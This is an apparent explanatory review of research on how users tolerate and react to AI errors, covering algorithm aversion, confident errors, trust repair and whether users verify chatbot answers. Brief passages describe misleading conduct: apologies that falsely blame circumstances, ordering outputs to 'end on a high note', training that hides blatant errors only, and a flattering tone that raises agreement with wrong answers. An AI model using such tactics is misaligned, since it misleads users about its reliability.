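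Both ratings were above the middle of the scale, even though the program was wrong half the time. The radiology staff would have accepted an error rate of only 6.8%. The ratings also depended on what people expected. Participants in an earlier test had expected about 75% accuracy. Some participants who used the less popular version first saw its true accuracy, an explanation with examples or a slider for adjusting the program. They rated it 5.23 on average, compared with 4.56 for those who saw none of these, although the program made the same errors for both groups.

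The cost of an error can also vary for a single device. Kay, Patel and Kientz, in *How Good is 85%?* (2015), asked 50 people to rate hypothetical products at different levels of accuracy. One was a home alarm that recognises strangers and either texts the owner or calls the police. The researchers modelled how acceptable people found the accuracy with a weighted average:

P^α · R^(1 − α)

P is the share of alerts that are genuine, R is the share of intruders the alarm detects, and α is the weight people place on avoiding false alerts. The estimate of α was 0.36 for text messages and 0.53 for calls to the police.

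In one comparison, a sensitive alarm detects 90% of intruders, but only 60% of its alerts are correct. A cautious alarm detects 60% of intruders, and 90% of its alerts are correct. If the alarms send text messages, the sensitive one scores 0.78 and the cautious one 0.69. If they call the police, the scores are 0.73 and 0.74, so the preference for the sensitive alarm disappears. The detectors are the same in both cases, but a false alert now brings the police.

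These results don't mean that chatbot users would prefer a guess to "I don't know". An abstention, like a missed meeting request, leaves the user with more work, but the user can see that the answer is missing and look elsewhere. A false answer is like a mistaken highlight only if the user can recognise the error. Users can see that a highlighted sentence contains no request by reading it, but they can't tell that a date of birth is wrong that way.

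### Do people adjust to the stakes?

If the break-even formula describes real behavior, people should be more careful when errors have worse consequences. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) provides a rough test. It surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with false answers from language models. Among those who used such models, 38% said they always checked the answers, 51% said they checked some, and 11% said they never did.

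A quarter of the participants said they decided whether to check an answer by considering what an error might lead to. They typically checked answers for work or university, but not general knowledge or facts that were unimportant to them. This is sensible if checking takes effort. If a check takes effort k and catches every error, it is worthwhile when eH is greater than k, where e is the error rate and H is the harm an uncaught error does. For example, if 5% of answers are wrong and the effort of a check equals a fifth of the value of a right answer, checking is worthwhile only when the harm from an error is more than four times the value of a right answer.

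One participant's rule for checking answers closely matches the formula. They were more likely to check an answer if a mistake would have a greater impact, if they knew too little to judge the answer themselves, and if it seemed illogical. These factors correspond to the harm an error would cause, the chance of catching it unaided, and the probability that the answer is wrong.

Another participant said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70% to 80% when the information had to be correct. Under the formula, higher stakes change how accurate an answer needs to be, but not how likely it is to be right. People seem to use "trust" for both, so their survey answers about trust are hard to convert into acceptable error rates.

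The survey supports the direction of the prediction but can't test its numbers, because nobody estimated what right and wrong answers were worth. Only 11% mentioned adjusting their trust to the situation, although the question was open and others may do so without mentioning it. Some participants relied on the model's summaries without checking them, despite saying that they always checked answers. The participants were probably more careful than most users, since the researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY that Ryser and colleagues cite, fewer than a third of users regularly checked what AI produced.

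Swedish physicians' reported habits also fit the prediction. According to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, just over 70% of respondents to a 2025 survey had tried chat-based AI tools, but few used them in clinical decisions.

### What happens when errors become more frequent?

The most direct way to find out what error rate people tolerate would be to give groups of users the same question-answering system with different rates of false answers and see who keeps using it. Such experiments are hard to find. The closest ones either test other kinds of AI or make search results less relevant instead of false.

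Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is the amount a person expects to earn.

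| Observed error rate | Expected earnings at that rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 30% | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.21 |

People who saw more errors bid less, but the difference was small. Between the lowest and highest error rates, expected earnings fell by 20 cents and bids by only six. Ten examples were probably too few to override what people already believed about AI. Participants also had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have doubted that they could get it to work. That would explain why bids were low, but bids should still have fallen further. If people thought their instructions would work 60% of the time, their bids should have dropped by 12 cents, from 27 after seeing 10% errors to 15 after seeing 50%.

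It made no significant difference whether the errors occurred on simple or complicated diagrams. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more.

Trust ratings can follow a different pattern. In an experiment with 165 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) measured trust in a program that classifies images of handwritten digits. Trust was much lower at a 30% error rate than at 3%, but hardly fell further between 30% and 60%. Most of the drop therefore happened below 30%, the range that matters most for current AI search, but the experiment does not show where in that range.

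The largest study of continued use, *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013), analysed an experiment on 2.2 million users of a commercial web search engine. For 47 days, about half of them received results from an older and worse ranking algorithm. This group used the search engine on an average of 4.500 days, 0.3% less than the 4.515 days for the other users. The study found no sign that more of them abandoned it.

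Some measures of use even rose at first, so a company that looked only at early activity could have mistaken the worse results for an improvement. On the first day, people with the worse results made 3.66 different queries per session instead of 3.57, because they had to search more to find what they wanted. They also started more sessions during the first three days. Sessions then declined, but the drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant.

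The experiment was mild, since the top few results often stayed the same. But people can cope with much worse results. Smith and Kantor, in *User Adaptation* (2008), had 36 people search for good sources on set topics. For some of the searches, a third of the participants always received lists that began at Google's 300th result, and another third usually did. Both groups were as successful as those who saw the normal results, because they changed how they searched.

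Users can adapt this way only if they notice that something is wrong. A searcher can skip an irrelevant link and rephrase the query, but a plausible false answer gives a chatbot user no reason to reject it or ask again. People who keep using a poor search engine may therefore have worked around its faults, while those who keep using an inaccurate chatbot may not have noticed its errors.

People may also tolerate more errors in practice than they say they would. Kay and colleagues asked 22 people in Seattle to rate the rain forecasts they used, and then to rate imaginary forecasts with stated error rates. At the same accuracy, people found the real forecasts more acceptable, and their ratings of the real forecasts depended less on accuracy. This may be because they had chosen these forecasts, or because nobody had told them how often the forecasts were wrong. The sample was very small, but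 the result suggests that stated limits such as the Danish 6.8% are a poor guide to when people would stop using a system.

### Why growing use does not prove acceptance

People increasingly use AI for information, despite its errors. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in 2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026. The share of British general practitioners who reported using general-purpose generative AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, according to figures cited in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*. In the United States, 17% of people reported asking such tools about health at least once a month.

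These people do not necessarily all accept error rates of 9% or 20%. Many use AI for tasks such as rewriting their own text, where false facts are less of a risk. Others check the answers that matter. Google also shows AI Overviews to people who only wanted a list of links, so the number of people who see them is a poor measure of how many want them.

People can also keep using AI heavily while its errors do damage. Ryser and colleagues cite a worldwide survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. More than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

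Users' reliance on an AI assistant may reveal little about its accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two assistants were equally persuasive.

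The researchers deliberately chose hard questions. Each had two possible answers, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, so participants had little knowledge to help them spot the assistant's errors. Errors on familiar subjects should be easier to notice. But people often ask AI questions because they don't know the answers, and they may never find out whether the AI was right.

Users in that position can't tell which side of the break-even rate they are on. Suppose a system gets 10% of answers wrong and a user notices one error in five. The system then seems wrong to the user only 2% of the time. If a right answer has a value of 1 and an undetected wrong one has a value of −19, the system is worth using only if its error rate is below about 6%. The user is therefore worse off relying on it, but has no obvious reason to stop.

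## What does one visible error do to trust?

Anyone who uses an AI system regularly will sooner or later get a wrong answer. If 1% of answers are wrong and errors are independent, a user who asks 100 questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99^100). At the 9% error rate that Oumi measured for Google's AI Overviews, the chance passes 50% by the eighth question. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 questions to about 10%, but someone who asks 1,000 questions again has a 63% chance.

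An error affects trust only if the user finds out about it. If 1% of answers are wrong and a user notices one error in five, the chance of noticing at least one error in 100 questions is 18%.

One error justifies some loss of trust if it comes early, but hardly any if it follows many right answers. Suppose a user expects 1% of answers to be wrong, and is as sure of this as if they had seen one error in 100 answers. If the next answer is wrong, the tally becomes two in 101, and the estimated error rate doubles to about 2%. If the error comes only after 99 more right answers, the tally is two in 200 and the estimate stays at 1%. Even the doubled estimate would rarely be a reason to stop using the model, because by the break-even formula it changes the decision only if a wrong answer does roughly 50 to 99 times as much harm as a right one does good.

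### The Bard advertisement

A well-known chatbot error appeared in a February 2023 advertisement for Bard, Google's new rival to ChatGPT. In a sample conversation, Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done so in 2004. Astronomers pointed out the mistake, and on 8 February shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

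The fall in the share price is weak evidence of how users' trust changed. Bard was open only to selected testers until late March, so the public had not yet used it. Investors were estimating Google's future profits, and many already feared that the company was falling behind. Microsoft had also presented a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot the day before, so nobody can tell how much of the $100 billion fall was due to one false sentence.

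Most people who saw the advertisement could not have spotted the error. The error became public because experts checked a demonstration that the whole industry was watching, and the answers people get in private don't get checked that way.

### People who have watched an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the paper that introduced the term, argues that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Its example is a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most drivers would not dwell on the mistake if the decision had been their own, but many would hesitate to rely on a GPS that had made it.

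In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They used information such as test scores and work experience to predict how well past students had done compared with their classmates, on a percentile scale. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions and learned the true results. A second group made 15 predictions themselves and learned the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for ten new students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

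Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. Yet those who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and when the alternative to the model was another person's predictions.

| Task and alternative to the model | Participants | How much larger human errors were | Drop in choosing the model after seeing both perform | Confidence in the model, unseen → seen | Confidence in the human, unseen → seen |
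|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own predictions | 361 | 21% | 41 points | 3.04 → 2.49 | 2.70 → 2.47 |
| Airline passengers, own predictions | 410 | 96% | 13 points | 3.40 → 3.34 | 2.85 → 2.90 |
| Airline passengers, own predictions (repeat) | 1,036 | 93% | 16 points | 3.75 → 3.34 | 2.92 → 2.78 |
| Students, another person's predictions | 354 | 21% | 24 points | 3.30 → 2.86 | 3.11 → 2.79 |

The drops are approximate, calculated from the published test statistics based on the assumption that about half of the participants chose the model overall. If the share was higher or lower, the drops would be somewhat smaller. Confidence is on a scale of one to five, and the figures compare a group that saw neither forecaster with one that saw only the model or only the human.

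Across all the groups, seeing the model perform significantly lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the human perform had that effect on confidence in the human only in the last one, even though the human made larger errors throughout. This supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't fully account for the results, because people who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, and most of them still chose the human. Most participants apparently would bet on the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human, and seeing its errors removed that advantage.

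Among participants who watched both forecasters, including 206 people in a fifth study, 83% saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. The lower preference for the model is therefore unlikely to be only a result of participants seeing it do badly by chance.

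Participants in this work saw many errors, although other researchers often cite it as evidence about a single error. The model's predictions for students were off by 22 percentiles on average, and fewer than one in five were accurate enough to earn the bonus. If every other prediction counts as a miss, a typical participant saw about 12 misses in 15 predictions. The experiments show how people react to a forecaster that is better than they are but usually wrong, and a chatbot that answers nine out of ten factual questions correctly leaves a different impression.

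The participants' choice also differed from a chatbot user's. In the first study, participants who preferred the model had to admit that it was better than they were, whereas people who ask a chatbot a question often have no answer of their own to defend. Participants in the last study, who chose between the model and a stranger, were more willing to bet on the model.

### Which errors do the most damage?

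How people react to an AI's error depends on the size of the error. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), an abstract from MIT, describes two experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster. Aversion to the AI disappeared as its error became smaller or the human's became larger. People turned away from the AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human. Doing worse than they had expected of an AI was not enough on its own to cause aversion.

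This is hard to reconcile with the airline task, in which the model's errors were half as large as people's own, yet seeing them still made people less willing to use it. Participants may have overestimated how accurate a human would be. If so, an algorithm would have to beat people's idea of human performance, which may be harder than beating actual humans.

How obvious an error is also seems to matter. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, a 2026 conference abstract by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. People avoided a predictive model more after a blatant mistake than after an equally large one that was harder to spot. The same was true of a language model in a reasoning task. A direct replication of an influential earlier study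 suggested that blatant mistakes also contribute to the aversion found in that study.

In two of these experiments, participants also saw another person make a blatant mistake, and they avoided that person much as they avoided the algorithm. Some of the apparent prejudice against machines may therefore be an ordinary reaction to a source that makes an obvious mistake. When Müller-Trede and colleagues increased participants' expertise, blatant mistakes put them off less. The abstract includes no explanation, but people who know more about a task may be better able to judge the rest of the algorithm's work.

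An easy mistake is usually a better reason to distrust a person than an AI, because a person who fails at easy tasks will probably fail at hard ones. A language model that miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which a child could count, may still give the correct date of a treaty. The research abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes people as projecting human difficulty onto AI. In laboratory experiments, people inferred too much from AI failures on tasks humans find easy and from AI successes on tasks humans find hard. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users drew strong conclusions from answers that were less humanlike but no less informative than others.

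The evidence is inconsistent. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, bids did not depend significantly on whether the AI had failed at simple or complicated diagrams. Participants saw successes and failures mixed together, so they may have noticed the number of failures more than the kind.

If blatant errors cause most of the loss of trust, developers can increase trust faster than accuracy. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are blatant and half are subtle, and training removes only the blatant ones. The error rate halves, but almost all the errors users would have reacted to are gone. Preference training could easily produce this result, because blatant errors are also the easiest for raters to penalise.

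The timing of an error can matter too. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people evaluate a program that flagged images as security risks or as harmful to children. Each person saw 14 images. A control group saw no errors, and everyone else saw one false alarm, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The program's accuracy was therefore the same in all three cases, but trust depended on when the error came and how serious it was. Freel and colleagues warn that a developer could arrange outputs to "end on a high note" to make a system seem more reliable than it is.

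### When people prefer the algorithm

People often prefer algorithms before they see any errors. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, a pattern they called algorithm appreciation. This held for visual estimates, forecasts about business and world politics, and some social judgments.

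Appreciation and aversion are compatible if people start with high expectations and lower them when they see errors. Han and Ko (2025) tested this sequence in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* with South Koreans who had invested in funds. In the first experiment, 189 people read identical recommendations. Those who believed an AI had produced them rated their trust at 4.79 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.44 among those who believed a human expert had.

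The second experiment gave 294 participants three rounds of advice. For about two thirds of the participants, the fund recommended in the second round lost money. The loss lowered their trust by roughly one point on the seven-point scale, compared with participants whose advice stayed accurate. So a single bad result clearly reduced trust, at least when people had seen only two or three results from the adviser.

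Han and Ko found that trust did not fall significantly more after an error when the adviser was an AI than when it was human, although they describe trust in AI as especially sensitive to errors. The theory of algorithm aversion depends on trust falling more for an AI. By the third round, average trust was higher than in the first in every group, including those who had seen an error. The decisions were hypothetical and the session took 15 to 20 minutes, so participants had little reason to stay distrustful.

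### Confident errors in question answering

Unlike forecasting models, chatbots usually answer in a tone of certainty. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to track how misplaced confidence affects trust over time. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI and the AI's stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises so that nobody could look up the answers.

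The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and it reported 45% to 85% confidence in right answers and 20% to 55% in wrong ones. After ten such questions, it gave some participants five wrong answers in a row with 70% to 100% confidence, followed by 45 normal questions. These participants bet an average of five cents, while a control group that saw only normal questions bet seven. They also became worse at judging the answers, getting 78% of their judgments right instead of 89%.

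Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors in a row | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings per question afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 3.7 cents |
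| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 2.9 cents |

A single confident error lowered bets by an estimated half a cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Five errors lowered them by 1.4 cents, and bets stayed low until the end of the game. More errors did not reduce bets further, but they did reduce earnings. The experiment doesn't prove that one error is harmless, because each group was too small to reveal a slight effect. All the experiments together had about 300 participants, who made 60 judgments each.

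Participants in the control group saw about 18 wrong answers in 60, yet they bet more as the game went on. The AI had reported low confidence in most of those answers, so participants could anticipate the errors. A run of errors that contradicted the AI's stated confidence did damage trust. This is a reason to reward calibration in training, as the RLCR method does, even if the error rate stays the same.

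Underconfidence also lowered earnings. Another group saw five correct answers in a row, each given with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell much less than after confident errors, but they then earned 4.2 cents per question, barely more than the 4.0 cents earned after five confident errors. The control group in that comparison earned 5.2 cents.

A current chatbot could plausibly give five confident errors in a row to a person asking about a little-known ancestor, because errors cluster around obscure topics. If errors were independent and 5% of answers were wrong, all five answers in a given run would be wrong about one time in three million.

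### What chatbot users report

Ryser and colleagues surveyed people about errors they had encountered in everyday use. Of the 187 participants who used language models, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Some in the last group described a gradual decline as they learned to question answers more.

We can't tell from these figures how often an error destroys trust, because only 68% of participants said they had experienced a hallucination, while 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. Trust can also stay unchanged because it was already low, as with one participant who had been "very skeptical from the beginning". The survey reached few people who avoided language models altogether, so it probably missed some who had given up on them.

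The survey itself led some participants to doubt AI answers they had already accepted. They had not known about hallucinations until the questionnaire showed them an example. One wrote that the example had made them unsure about every answer they had ever received from AI. Another, who had relied on ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it. Neither had caught the chatbot making an error in their own work.

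Losing trust in a chatbot after one visible error can be reasonable. Users who believed that chatbots look up facts in a database learn from one invented fact that they were wrong, but those who already expected occasional inventions learn almost nothing new from it. How much trust users lose after an error therefore depends partly on what developers have told them to expect.

### Blame that spreads

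An error on one subject can also reduce people's trust in answers on another. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by mixing trivia and mathematics questions, with confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. More than half of the loss of trust therefore carried over to a subject in which the AI's confidence was as reliable as before.

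Distrust can spread to other systems too. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied errors by AI in government, in areas such as welfare benefits and law enforcement. Across 13 studies with 3,724 participants, people generalised more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as all alike, as they tend to see groups they don't belong to, while seeing an official who makes a mistake as an individual.

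Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, found the same asymmetry in four experiments set in different contexts. They offer another explanation, that people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its errors. Both explanations could be true. If an error reflects a fixed property of the technology, there is no reason to expect a different product to be free of it.

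People are partly justified in trusting other AI systems less after one makes an error. Two chatbots may run on the same model, and developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, so chatbots often share weaknesses. If one chatbot invents a reference, that is evidence that another might do the same, but much weaker evidence that a program that reads X-rays is unreliable. Neither set of experiments shows how much people overgeneralise, because both compare reactions to AI with reactions to humans.

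Developers also have less incentive to reduce errors if users blame AI in general for them, because the company responsible for a mistake avoids some of the blame and more careful competitors lose some trust too. A developer could publish error rates to set its product apart, but users would find these hard to compare because existing tests differ.

### Do explanations and apologies repair the damage?

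In the investment experiment, half of the participants who had seen a loss then read an explanation that covered points such as a decline in biotechnology shares, the limits of the system and the importance of diversification. Han and Ko report that explanations significantly improved the recovery of trust, but the benefit appears smaller in their averages. Trust rose from 4.50 in the first round to 4.75 in the third with an explanation, and from 4.55 to 4.73 without one. Because the two groups finished almost level, the significant result must come mainly from a difference between them in the second round. Participants whose adviser had made no error finished at 4.88.

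An experiment with 261 people, summarised by TU Dortmund, compared explanations with human-like attempts at repair after a conversational AI had failed. Both restored self-reported trust to a similar degree, but significantly more people kept using the system after an explanation.

Admitting the mistake may matter more than the wording. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants built LEGO cars with instructions from a language model. They trusted the assistant more if it pointed out its mistakes than if it didn't try to repair trust, and early admissions tended to work better than late ones. An assistant can only point out errors it detects, and with factual questions the user usually has to find the error first.

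*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of chatbot apology: a bare "I'm sorry", an expression of empathy, and an explanation of how the mistake had happened. The 162 participants were shown short conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, a fictional user objected, and the chatbot apologised and corrected itself. They saw two apologies at a time and chose the better one.

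In a study by Ashktorab and colleagues, participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error. But when the chatbot had suggested stereotypically female careers to a user named Alice, they preferred empathy. When it had invented a journal article, the case closest to an ordinary hallucination, they had no clear preference. The study measured which apology people liked, not whether it restored their trust. Every conversation also ended with a successful correction, so the results don't apply to chatbots that apologise and then repeat the error.

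In studies of robots, apologies alone have not reliably repaired trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three earlier studies in which an apology repaired trust, three in which it did not, and one in which it made matters worse.

Researchers also disagree about whether a system should take the blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people judged AI agents to be more intelligent and likeable when the agents accepted blame than when they shifted it to others. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* describes an investment game with 193 people. According to the summary by Ashktorab and colleagues, human-like agents restored more trust by blaming themselves, but machine-like ones did better by blaming circumstances. Blaming circumstances may reassure users that the machine itself works properly. But if circumstances didn't cause the error,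 the apology restores trust by making another false statement.

After an apology, people's reports can differ from their behaviour. An experiment summarised on the website OwnYourAI measured how far people moved towards an adviser's estimate. If someone first guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 150, the advice has a weight of 0.5. This weight fell more when the adviser that made the error was an AI, but people's stated confidence did not show the same difference. The decline was steeper in objective tasks than in subjective ones. Explaining the cause of the error helped restore the weight only in objective tasks, where blaming an external cause worked better than having the AI blame itself.

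Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from mistakes. This belief seems to make AI errors so damaging, and the researchers tried to change it. One remedy was to show past results in which the algorithm improved over time. Another was to give it a name that suggested learning. Both increased trust, and people also chose the algorithm more often when real rewards depended on the choice. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people forecasting the number of calls to a call centre relied more on an algorithm after watching it improve.

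The remedy based on past results gives users real evidence, whereas the one based on a name could make any system look better. For chatbots, the assumption that algorithms don't learn is also partly correct. A chatbot can correct itself within a conversation, but this normally leaves the model unchanged, so it may give the same wrong answer to the next person who asks. Improvement usually comes with a new version, and even then it can be uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol improved more on the specific errors that users had flagged than in its overall error rate on the same conversations. A user who returned to check an old mistake would therefore have found more improvement than one who asked something new.

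## Do users catch rare errors, and do expressions of doubt help?

Users can limit the harm from a false answer by checking it before they act on it. As models become more accurate, though, each check is less likely to find an error, so users have less reason to check. A model could help by expressing doubt about answers that are probably wrong, but only if the doubt is reliable and users act on it.

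### Why accurate systems get checked less

By the earlier rule, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate times the harm from an unnoticed error exceeds the effort of the check. If the harm is 10 and the effort is 0.5 on the same scale, checking is worthwhile above an error rate of 5%, so it is worthwhile at 10% but not at 1%.

Real checks miss some errors. If a check finds nine errors in ten, the dividing line moves to 5.6%. The table shows the results per 100 answers for a user who checks only when checking is worthwhile.

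| Error rate | Worth checking? | Errors that get through | Harm from those errors | Cost of checking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 1 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 6% | Yes | 0.6 | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| 5% | No | 5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1% | No | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1% | No | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the error rate falls from 6% to 5%, the user stops checking, and the number of errors that get through rises from 0.6 to 5 per 100 outputs. The user is still slightly better off, because the effort saved outweighs the harm from the extra errors. But the error rate has to fall to 1% before as few errors get through as at 10%, when the user checked everything.

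The total burden of checking and errors falls as the model improves, but the user may not bear all of it. A lawyer who stops checking references saves time, but a client may suffer if the model invents a court case. A somewhat more accurate model can therefore be worse for people affected by answers that someone else didn't check.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raises the same concern, that people might stop checking if AI is right often enough. It adds that double-checking can use up the hours AI saves. It also cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

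### Do people check AI search results?

An experiment in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when an error follows a run of good answers. Ninety people chose between two cars five times by comparing the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a search tool based on GPT-3.5. The tool was usually right about the first four pairs but tended to give the wrong cargo space for a car in the fifth.

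| | Conventional search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right decisions, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right decisions, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

On the fifth pair of cars, 27 of the 51 people using AI search received a wrong answer, and all 27 made the wrong choice. None of them asked again about either car. The people who chose correctly had worded their questions differently or split them into simpler ones and received correct answers, so they had not caught an error either. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

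AI search could still be worthwhile if such errors are rare. Suppose one decision in 20 is like the fifth. Over 20 decisions, AI search would save 36 minutes and lead to about half an extra wrong decision on average, or one for roughly every 78 minutes saved. That may be acceptable for someone comparing hotels but not for someone comparing medicines.

People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave 22 people four yes-or-no health questions and an interface with both web search and a GPT-3.5 chatbot. Participants answered each question before and after searching.

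| Question | Right before | Right after | Confidence before → after (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | 64% | 36% | 1.4 → 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent tooth decay? | 77% | 100% | 3.8 → 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | 55% | 95% | 2.8 → 5.4 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | 59% | 14% | 2.1 → 5.5 |

Average accuracy across the four questions fell from 64% to 61%, while confidence more than doubled. The chatbot was not the only cause. People who used only the chatbot were right 76% of the time, compared with 77% for those who used only web search. Participants who used both were right just 47% of the time, at least partly because they tended to use both on the two hardest questions.

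The chatbot seemed to discourage checking. In the 17 cases where participants used only the chatbot, Mayerhofer and colleagues saw just one attempt to verify an answer. But participants who tried to verify answers were no more likely to be right. Many of the attempts consisted of judging whether a website looked trustworthy.

### Who checks, and when?

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether being able to search the web protects chatbot users from wrong answers. They showed 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button for searching the web. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

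Whether participants checked an answer depended more on the person than on the question. The extension recorded visits to ordinary web pages on all six questions for 82 participants and on none for 63. Only the remaining 54 checked some answers this way and not others, although 115 participants said they checked selectively. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong had no detectable effect on checking.

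If that pattern holds for everyday use, users are about as likely to check a wrong answer as a right one. Someone who checks one answer in ten will then check about one error in ten, and may not recognise it as an error.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages did not make participants more accurate, partly because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict. They had first planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had got wrong, but current chatbots could answer most of these. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so the difference may come from the people rather than the extra checking.

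Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot's tone was warm. Half of them used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis, while the others saw the same answers in a neutral tone. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust it.

People who know a subject can also spot errors by judging whether an answer is plausible. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations substantially lower trust ratings than right ones, even before they learned which were wrong. Some errors evidently looked implausible to them. A layperson asking a chatbot about the same case would have less knowledge to judge the answer by.

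### Does it help to tell people to be sceptical?

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a stronger version of this warning in four experiments at Paderborn University, with 131 participants in total. People classified abstract shapes, or judged whether pictures were real or fake, with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers told half of them to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice.

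The instruction did not help. The sceptical group accepted 44% of the wrong advice and the other group 46%, too small a difference to be evidence of an effect. On a standard measure of how well people distinguish two categories, advice raised the sceptical group's score by 0.85 and the other group's by 0.89. The sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice, which cancelled out any benefit from resisting wrong advice.

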